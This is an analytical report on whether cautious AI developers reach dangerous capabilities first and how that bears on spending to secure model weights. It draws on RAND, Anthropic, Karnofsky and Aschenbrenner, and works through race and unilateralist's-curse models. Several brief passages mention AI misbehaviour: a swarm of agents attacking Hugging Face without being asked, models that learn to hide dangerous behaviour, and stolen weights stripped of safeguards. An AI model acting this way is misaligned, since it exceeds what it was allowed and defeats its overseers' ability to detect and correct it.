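# Whether cautious developers reach dangerous AI capabilities first, and what that means for security spending

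## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems own trained models that rival companies, criminals and foreign governments might try to steal. A developer can spend money and accept slower work to prevent theft. A charitable funder can pay for security specialists, and a government can share intelligence about attackers. The value of this spending seems to depend on who holds the model first. If the first holder is careful, security keeps a dangerous tool out of worse hands. Preventing theft seems less valuable if the first holder is reckless, because security then protects the advantage of an organisation that people already have reason to fear.

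Arguments for security tend to assume that the developer being protected is careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that thieves would escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now push leading companies to deploy their models safely. That difference matters only to the extent that those pressures work on the companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a hostile state could steal a model, erasing years of technological advantage, and that this could also make a race between countries worse. How bad the loss would be depends on what the owner would have done with the advantage.

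The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, so a government or company that wants strong protection for a future model must start paying before anyone knows who will build it. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, so both sides are arguing about thefts they expect.

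### What there is to steal

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leader is the frontier developer that reaches a given capability first, so one company can lead in hacking while another leads in biology. The lead is the gap, in time or ability, between the leader and the next developer.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm if misused or left uncontrolled, such as advanced hacking or helping people make biological weapons. *AI security*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced in April 2026 that it was delaying the release of a model named Mythos. Anthropic said Mythos had found security flaws, and ways to exploit them, in every major operating system and web browser. A dangerous capability can still have many good uses,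 such as fixing software. The team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. They are an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. A thief would also need the model's architecture, its structure before training, but RAND thought an attacker might work this out from the weights.

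The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and alter, so there is nothing left to steal. The question here therefore concerns closed models.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind progress in AI, can leak as well as weights. A later RAND report deals with these insights, which are far harder to contain than a file on a guarded server because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another developer's model to copy some of that model's abilities without access to its weights. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others by any route, so a company could lose its lead through diffusion even if its weights were perfectly secure.

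### Safety and security

Safety means preventing harm from the AI system itself, through accident, misuse or loss of control. Security means protecting models, code and research from theft and tampering. In a pharmacy, locking the drugs cabinet to keep thieves away from the morphine is security, while limiting the dose so that the morphine doesn't kill the patient is safety.

"AI security" is used in several senses, which causes some confusion. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a forum post by a security practitioner, distinguishes between protecting AI systems in general from outside attack, using AI to attack or defend other software, and protecting frontier developers against theft. This report uses the term in the third sense, extended to include protection against tampering.

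A security failure can undo safety work. Many of the limits on what a model will do are in or close to its weights, according to *AI Security Priorities*, so someone who steals the weights could remove those limits and pass on an unrestricted copy.

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and set a security level against each. At each level a system can probably withstand the attackers named:

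- SL1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random.
- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy openings and make a moderate effort.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most of the standard operations of the world's leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority (and here RAND claims only that a system "could plausibly" hold).

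The classes of attacker differ widely in ability. In an example from RAND's press release, which assumes a victim with the defences of an average technology company, an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that a model runs on, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80 per cent chance. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and costs rise steeply from one level to the next. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The scale describes what a given set of defences will stop, but it doesn't specify which level a given model ought to have.

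### Two distinctions about caution

A developer is safety-conscious, or cautious, if it will give up speed or revenue to reduce risk. A relatively cautious developer gives up more than its rivals do, and an absolutely cautious one gives up enough for the risk at hand. People who say the leading developer is cautious often mean that it is relatively cautious, then draw conclusions that hold only if it is absolutely cautious.

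Suppose a new model needs six months of testing before anyone has good reason to trust it. Those six months are part of its safety tax, which is the extra time and money needed to make a system safe, plus any performance lost in doing so. The leader is willing to wait two months, and each of its rivals would wait two weeks. The leader is the most careful developer in the field, but it still releases the model four months too early. Preventing theft does some good here, since a thief would probably test even less, but it doesn't make the leader test for the remaining four months.

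Something similar appears in developers' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparative assessment, quotes Anthropic's security standard at the time, which covered threats from criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic added that it expected to need a higher standard that would stop theft by state-level adversaries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other developers have made no public security commitments at all. A company with Anthropic's standard is cautious compared with them, but it still falls short of the security it expects to need.

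The other distinction concerns the effects of competition. The selection effect is competition's influence on which kind of developer ends up in front. Investors who see no need for safety spending may fund a company that buys more computing power instead, and a cautious company may turn down profitable contracts. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum essay whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, makes both points and cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. If the essay is right, reckless companies could take the lead without any company becoming more reckless.

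The incentive effect is how being ahead or behind changes how careful a given developer is. A developer with a one-year lead has time to run a long test that the same developer would skip if a competitor were two weeks behind.

Either effect could explain why a leading developer is careful, and each implies different advice for a funder. If some companies are more careful than others, the funder should identify and help them. If a comfortable lead makes almost any company more careful, security is useful to whichever company is ahead, because it keeps the lead from disappearing suddenly. The two effects can also work in opposite directions. Competition might put the least cautious developer ahead, and a secure lead might then make it somewhat more careful.

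### How the question arose

In June 2019, two staff members of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019), which advised people who wanted to work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs). They expected increasingly sophisticated attackers, including states, to target the leading AI projects. They claimed that theft would make a malicious or incautious actor more likely to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, or another AI of comparable impact. Theft would also intensify the races between developers, so the winner would deploy in a hurry, with too little time for robustness checks or for alignment research, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

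Zabel and Muehlhauser presented this as a common view among people who had studied the matter, though those people still disagreed about the size of the various risks. The first claim, that theft makes incautious deployment more likely, holds only if the victim is more cautious than the thief, and the post offers no argument that it would be. The closest it comes is a footnote on incentives, where they wrote that even a developer too far ahead to fear being overtaken will probably invest more willingly in extensive safety checks if its managers are also confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. On this reasoning, a lead and good security work best together, because a long lead does little to reassure a developer that expects theft.

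According to the post, Open Philanthropy had been searching since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, without finding one. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that the whole field of catastrophic risk then had demand for between three and fifteen such people. With so few specialists available, it mattered a good deal whom they protected.

In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, wrote a sequel in a personal capacity, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They restated both claims as benefits of security. Better protection would reduce the competitive pressure on organisations developing AGI and make it harder for incautious or uncooperative actors to get AGI by hacking. They also included suppliers among the targets. They argued that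 when the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia, less cautious actors stood to gain designs that could speed up their own work on AI chips.

Ladish and Heim reported that experts tend to agree that anyone who seeks to build AGI should be extremely cautious. These experts are calling for caution in the absolute sense, not predicting that the first developer to build AGI will be that cautious.

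Both claims drew objections. One reader replied under the 2022 post that security takes money and time, so projects that skip it move faster. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, similarly writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company which sharply raises its security on its own will slow both its research and its products. If only careful companies accept that delay, security spending gives careless ones another competitive advantage. Jordan disputes the claim about races in *Hot Take*, arguing that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive, because training a model would bring little profit if anyone could steal it, whereas the winner might dominate everyone else if nobody could. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* describes this as a possible side effect and does not conclude that security does harm overall. Jordan, Zabel and Muehlhauser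 could all be right, since protection from theft may attract more money into a race while the fear of theft hurries those who are close to winning it.

There are three main views. The first is that the leader will probably be relatively careful, so security protects a lead worth having. The second is that competition tends to put a careless developer in front. The third, which critics such as Jordan dispute, is that security is worth buying whoever leads. Much of the disagreement is about five questions: who has reached dangerous capabilities first, whether technologies are most dangerous when they are new, whether being ahead makes a developer more careful, how long a lead lasts, and what more security would cost and achieve.

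## The case that the leader will be cautious and security protects its lead

People who expect a careful developer to lead don't need to believe that AI executives are unusually good people. They can point to what the frontier demands of anyone who works there. Pieced together from the writings of several people who lean this way, the argument runs as follows:

1. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and the bill keeps growing. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company expected the computation behind the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years.
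2. Those few are easy to watch and have a great deal to lose. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, hoped that leading companies would promise not to build systems that fail a test for danger. Newer companies would then feel pressure to promise the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors, and governments could later turn the promises into law.
3. Frontier developers meet a danger before anyone else because they run the tests. Anthropic expected that convincing evidence of danger in large models could come only from working with large models.
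4. Concern about risk attracts skilled people. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice.
5. The first developer to hold a dangerous capability is therefore likely to handle it more carefully than a later developer or a thief would.

The argument is strongest when the developer's rival is a thief. Someone who copies the weights doesn't pay for training, works in secret, has run none of the developer's tests and doesn't need to recruit people who worry about risk. But the thieves that matter most are states, and a state that can break into a well-defended company can also afford to run its own tests. For states, the argument has to depend on their secrecy and on what they want the model for.

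The argument gives much less reason to expect the leader to be more cautious than the company in second place, which has raised similar sums, answers to similar regulators and hires from the same pool of people. If the first four steps are right, they show that frontier developers as a group are more careful than outsiders, but not that the most careful of them will lead.

Some of the steps can also have the opposite effect. Legal exposure can discourage caution. Karnofsky points out that shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable system, even one that posed a risk of global catastrophe. Developers who run the tests may also misunderstand the results. He warns that training a system out of dangerous behaviour may instead teach it to hide that behaviour until people can no longer stop it.

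Developers sometimes find a danger by accident. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that this attack and the speed at which AI now helps to build better AI convinced him that the industry must slow down. He adds that Anthropic had seen similar but less severe incidents. Frontier developers did see this danger early, as the argument predicts, but because their own precautions had failed.

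### Anthropic's reasons for building at the frontier

Anthropic builds AI even though it says AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. In a 2023 statement, it defended this mainly on research grounds. It argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. It also argued that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and that paying to query another company's model isn't enough because they have to examine and retrain the model itself.

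Anthropic admitted that it faces a difficult trade-off. Safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As an example, the company cited its handling of the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also said that if safety proved close to impossible, it would gather the evidence, warn others and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI.

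These are all reasons to be near the frontier, and a company in second place could do the same research. Anthropic has written more about influence in its recent statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

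Amodei calls the intended effect a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because staff and customers reward those practices. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that a company in any position can start such a race, but that the leader can influence others more strongly. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

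This case depends heavily on the condition "if powerful AI is coming regardless". Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) answers that a company that races to set an example also causes others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the example doesn't justify the added racing. Evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals wouldn't answer his objection, which is that Anthropic isn't careful enough in absolute terms.

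In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak writes that the company's founders, funders and employees all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that the statement never explains why they would resist. Amodei's 2026 reply is that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

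### Karnofsky's minefield

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Zabel and Muehlhauser worked, and he now works at Anthropic. In 2022 he compared developing powerful AI to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. A developer that moves too fast may set one off, but if it moves too slowly, someone less cautious may reach powerful AI first.

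He hoped that at any given time cautious developers and governments would together have enough power to "contain" the incautious ones, meaning to stop them from deploying dangerous systems or stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. The cautious side would probably need powerful AI of its own to do this. It would use safe systems to find and patch security holes, speed up safety research and watch for dangerous projects elsewhere.

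Security matters to this plan because a single theft shifts power from cautious developers to incautious ones. Karnofsky therefore recommended that developers publish safety techniques widely, share evidence of dangerous capabilities more selectively and keep the weights to themselves. He admitted that these categories overlap, since a technique that makes a system safer may also help someone build one. He also doubted that the market would provide enough protection, because a normal business needs to keep out ordinary hackers but seldom a determined state.

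He argued for security at more length in a 2023 interview, excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that in almost every good future he could describe, no evil person steals the weights. He thought this held whether the main worry was misuse or a system that pursues its own aims, because a thief can strip out a model's safeguards.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which a state such as China could easily pay. Karnofsky replied that people often fail at very hard tasks, whatever their budget. A state might bungle several attempts and lose months, and by then the developer could have a better model. A state that risks being caught stealing a model is also in a weaker position than one that can steal it unnoticed, especially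 if other countries would punish the theft. Wiblin also suggested that developers who can't protect a model shouldn't train it. Karnofsky answered that this was not much of a plan unless everyone in the world agreed to it permanently.

His reply about months is persuasive as far as it goes, because it doesn't require perfect security. But the value of those months depends on how the developer uses them, and in the interview he assumed the developer should have them. He wanted people "with good values" to control more of the most powerful systems. He was more guarded in the 2022 essay, where he described cautious developers winning as a hope and said that the world was very far from having decision-makers who understood the risks and were prepared to act on them.

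Karnofsky's account of the race has shifted. In 2022 he worried about two companies that would both love to go slowly but race because each fears the other. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he rejected the common view that everyone in AI wants to slow down and feels forced to race. If he is right, developers differ in what they want as well as in the pressure they face. Who leads therefore matters more, and a careless leader wouldn't become careful merely because its rivals fell behind.

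### The national version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in 2024. He feared above all that China would steal the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself. China could then use copies of the model to improve AI very quickly, even from far behind, and the United States would have to rush in response. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making such systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

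In this version of the argument, the cautious developer is the American one. Aschenbrenner expected a responsible American project to take precautions that China would skip. But he also accused America's leading developers of treating security as an afterthought and refusing basic measures that required any sacrifice. If they neglect to guard against theft, which threatens their own profits, they seem unlikely to take more care over harms that fall mostly on other people.

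The substitution is partly justified when the worry is misuse. Someone who fears that an authoritarian government would use AI for repression or conquest has a reason to keep weights away from it, however careless the American developer is. The substitution is less justified when the worry is an accident or loss of control, because a system that escapes its makers is dangerous whichever country they live in. A country also contains many developers, so keeping Chinese spies out of every American company protects the most reckless along with the most careful, and it does nothing to stop a reckless company from releasing its model.

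Anthropic now also argues partly in national terms. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. In September Amodei asked policymakers to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on chip smuggling and prevent such distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" because if they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

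On this argument, the purpose of a lead is to allow a slowdown, but someone still has to decide when the lead is long enough to start one. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. If it does, the US would never use its lead to slow down, however well security protected that lead.

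### Whether one careful developer can change the others

A careful leader might reduce risk well beyond its own models. It could find and publish a reliable way to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, or build a safe model that also sells well. Rivals could no longer say that safety is impossible or ruinous, because a competitor would have achieved it. Regulators could hold every developer to the same standard, and customers might prefer a system that was unlikely to act against them.

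Amodei offers some evidence that one company's responsible practices influence others. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. thezvi suspects that some candidates cite the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. Amodei is also a chief executive describing his own company's influence, so his account deserves less weight than a record of what rivals changed.

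A better test came in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI then made the same commitment, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, advocated similar steps across the industry. By December, however, Mowshowitz reported that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The secrecy that protects a lead was therefore also limiting outside checks on the leader's behavior.

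The main objection is that one careless developer can undo the work of a careful one. A published method helps only those who adopt it. Karnofsky imagined that a safe system might take only 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, and he still found the situation nerve-wracking because so many developers might not make that effort. A working example shows that safety is possible, but skipping it is still easier. A company that depends on its lead will also be reluctant to share its best methods, because doing so may give competitors valuable secrets.

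The objection is more serious the more damage one bad system can do. As long as a careless developer's failures are limited and visible, they may even help the careful developer by showing others what goes wrong. Once a single system could design weapons that could kill most people, a careful developer's example would come too late. The proof-of-concept argument therefore supports having a careful developer in the lead early, while its example can still influence the others.

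### What to protect first

If the leader is careful, security spending should go first to protecting its model weights, and the work has to begin years before the dangerous model exists. Aschenbrenner thought that real protection against states would require new hardware, several rounds of trial and error, and data centres cut off from the internet for both training and running models. A country that started late would have to either continue with a model that spies could copy or wait and lose its lead.

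He thought developers needed to protect their techniques sooner than their weights, though. He argued that stealing the weights of GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, would have done China little good, whereas developers were already working out the techniques behind much stronger models. He estimated that those secrets were worth as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power. Even a developer that guarded both its weights and its techniques would lose some of its lead, because rivals also learn from published research and from watching which methods succeed, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

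Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky both wanted governments involved. Aschenbrenner argued that a company might refuse a security measure that slowed it by 10 per cent because it feared its competitors, even though the country would be far better off if every company accepted the delay. Karnofsky favoured minimum security requirements for anyone who trains a frontier model. Such requirements would cover careful and careless developers alike, so a government could adopt them without judging which developers were careful.

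A charitable funder with only a handful of security specialists to place has to choose which company gets them, and Karnofsky said in 2023 that such specialists were still scarce. The argument implies that the funder should choose the company most likely to lead. But the funder has to choose years in advance, and it also has to be right that the company will be careful when it reaches dangerous capabilities.

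## The case that competition puts a careless developer in front

A funder who backs a careful company years in advance is betting that it will still be in front when dangerous capabilities arrive. Competition is a reason to expect the funder to lose that bet, because caution takes time and AI development seems to reward speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, compares AI development to a winner-take-all contest in which the first company to reach key capabilities collects a disproportionate share of the rewards. If that is right, then among equally able companies, the first to reach a dangerous capability will probably be one that spent little time on caution.

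This is a claim about odds, so a single careful leader wouldn't refute it. A careful company can win through luck or ability, and how often it wins depends on how much caution slows it down and how many rivals it has.

### What caution costs in a race

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Each team in a race draws a random capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A careless team's score is its capability, a cautious team's score is its capability minus 0.2 for the time it spends on precautions, and the highest score wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) scores teams in much the same way but lets each team choose its level of caution, which is fixed here.

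Suppose the cautious team draws a capability of 0.7, which caution lowers to a score of 0.5. It beats one careless rival half the time, but it beats three only if they all draw less than 0.5, which happens one time in eight. Averaged over every capability the cautious team might draw, its chance of winning is 32 per cent against one careless rival (0.8²/2) and about 10 per cent against three (0.8⁴/4). If caution didn't lower its score, its chances would be 50 and 25 per cent. In general, if caution lowers a team's score by *k*, the team beats *n* careless rivals with probability (1 − *k*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1).

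| Cost of caution | Chance of beating one careless rival | Chance of beating three careless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 3% |

Extra rivals would lower any team's chances, but they hurt a cautious team more. With three careless rivals, at least one has probably drawn a capability too high for the cautious team to match once precautions have set it back. A single careless team racing three cautious ones also does well, winning about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if no team took precautions.

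Security spending that protects whichever team leads would protect a careless team 68 per cent of the time in the two-team race, and about 90 per cent of the time when the cautious team faces three careless rivals.

In the same example, a head start of 0.2 would cancel the careful company's disadvantage and bring its chances back to 50 and 25 per cent. That head start could come from money, better researchers or an early discovery. If the disadvantage from caution is only 0.05, luck and ability mostly decide the race and the selection effect is small. The figure of 0.2 is not based on any measurement, so the example can show how selection works but not how strong it is among real companies.

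### When every developer means well

The race argument assumes that some developers care less about risk than others. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the wrong developer could go first even if all of them cared equally and wanted only the common good. For example, several developers might each be able to release a system that would do more harm than good. Each would study the risk independently and go ahead only if it expected the benefits to be larger. Even if most judged correctly and held back, the one that most underestimated the danger could release its system, and everyone else would have to live with the result.

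If each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a 10 per cent chance of error each, that probability is 41 per cent for five developers and 88 per cent for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

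Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The paper also gives an example closer to AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

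Rotblat cared about the danger, and he acted because he feared what a worse rival would do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, finds the same pattern among developers. If a developer believes it is safer than its rival, the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry, even when its own safety work is inadequate. The developer in front could therefore be the one that worries most about AI, but it wouldn't be cautious, since it hasn't given up any speed.

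The 41 per cent figure depends on developers making their mistakes independently. Developers read much of the same research, hire from one another and run similar tests, so they may well make the same mistakes. If five developers always made the same judgement, the chance that any of them wrongly went ahead would be 10 per cent, the same as for one developer. If their judgements only partly overlapped, the chance would be between 10 and 41 per cent.

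Shared judgement is less reassuring if the developers share a bias. Bostrom and colleagues, discussing who should get a vote on a risky project, point out that some people lack the means to carry it out only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. Similarly, many of the people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build will never start a company that builds it, so those who do start one may lean towards going ahead. Five developers who always agree and are wrong 40 per cent of the time are about as dangerous as five independent ones who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time.

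Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this history as an objection to their argument. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why acting alone often does little damage. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of later testing exist to catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three. This answers the historical objection well, because the mavericks of the past mostly worked where other people could still correct their mistakes.

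### Openness and the most careless person

Only a few developers can afford to train a frontier model, and publishing the research would let many more people do so. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), just after OpenAI announced that it would make its work freely available. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving the careful side an advantage.

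Publication removes that advantage. While Dr. Good is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on. Alexander concluded that openness risks letting "the most careless person in the world" set the speed of AI research. He accepted that openness also prevents anyone from using sole possession of a powerful AI to dominate everyone else, and thought this benefit would matter most if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control.

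In terms of the worked example, publication gives a careless rival everything the cautious team has achieved, without the 0.2 penalty. The cautious team then can't win, however able it is. Theft has the same effect, so Alexander's reasoning also supports guarding Dr. Good's research, but gives much less reason to guard Dr. Amoral's.

Gan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about openness in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using an economic model of developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If they all published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan adds that real publication would fall short of this ideal because companies would publish late, keep some research private and reveal their findings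 to foreign rivals.

The two conclusions differ mainly because they assume different kinds of developers. Every developer in Gan's model knows the risk and stands to lose from a catastrophe, whereas Dr. Amoral ignores it. Openness might well ease the race among similar, well-informed companies. But Alexander's warning applies if even one developer ignores the risk and has enough computing power to use what the others publish.

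### What investors and customers reward

Money could increase a careful company's disadvantage or make up for it. One forum writer expects investors to increase it by favouring companies that spend little on safety. Safety checks use computing power, and each failed check can send a company back to retrain its model. A company that skips them can build a better model, which attracts more investment and helps build the next model, so a small early advantage grows. The writer concedes that the link between caution and slowness may be the weakest part of the argument, and that the top companies still had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

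Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to each side. Its caution lost it customers. In late February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the defence secretary said this was because Amodei had refused to remove safeguards from its model, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

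Investors didn't abandon the company, though. When it filed to go public that June, Rolfes (2026) asked in PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* what its prospectus would have to show to justify a $965 billion valuation. That valuation is hard to reconcile with a general rule that investors favour reckless companies. It is weaker evidence of how investors would treat a company that was careful enough in absolute terms, because they may so far have tolerated only modest caution.

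It also isn't clear that caution put Anthropic in a strong position. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described the company as ahead in the AI race, but gave most of the credit to its early focus on business customers. It added that the lead could be fleeting because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. A careful company can use such an advantage to take precautions, just as the cautious team in the worked example can use its head start, but a careless competitor can pursue business customers too. Skilled people who join a company because it is careful are a more dependable advantage, since a careless competitor would have to change its behaviour to attract them.

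Caution may help a developer win business customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that safety problems can damage corporate customers' trust. He also wants investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. Caution probably sells best when the customer gets the benefit. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records, but it has much less reason to pay for months of checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that benefit goes to everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can prevent competition from reducing safety. Liability could give a developer a financial reason to consider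 harm to people who aren't its customers.

Anthropic now accepts much of the selection argument. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards needed for increasingly capable models in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company justified substantially revising the policy in February 2026 mainly by saying that risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

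The company may be right about its rivals. But if a careful developer keeps its place by relaxing its commitments, a funder who backed it for its caution could end up with a leader less cautious than the one it chose.

### Rules and shared methods before one company's defences

If competition favours careless developers, a single company's defences are a poor place to start spending. The company may be careless, or it may be careful and lose its lead. A rule that binds every developer avoids both problems. In the worked example, a rule that made every team give up the 0.2 would restore the originally cautious team's chances to 50 and 25 per cent. The winner would also have taken the precautions.

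Gan's model shows how much more a common rule might achieve than one developer's restraint. When the model's three companies race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure borrowed from a scenario rather than an estimate of the real risk. If one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, the others slow down only partly and the chance falls to 57 per cent. If a rule holds all three to that level, the chance falls to 6 per cent. The exact numbers mean little outside the model. But all three companies in it fear a catastrophe, and a competitor that didn't would have even less reason to slow down when another company did.

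Existing rules have so far done little to spread the burden of caution evenly among developers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish such frameworks. Requiring publication makes a careless company easier to identify, but doesn't by itself ensure that its framework is good. The White House Accord sets no limit on the speed of development, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

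National rules also don't solve the problem between countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone simply obeys national law, the country most optimistic about a risky project will be the most likely to allow it. As a precedent for collective restraint, they cite a large group of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Those scientists belonged to one profession and didn't have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, so AI companies in rival countries would probably find such an agreement harder to reach and keep.

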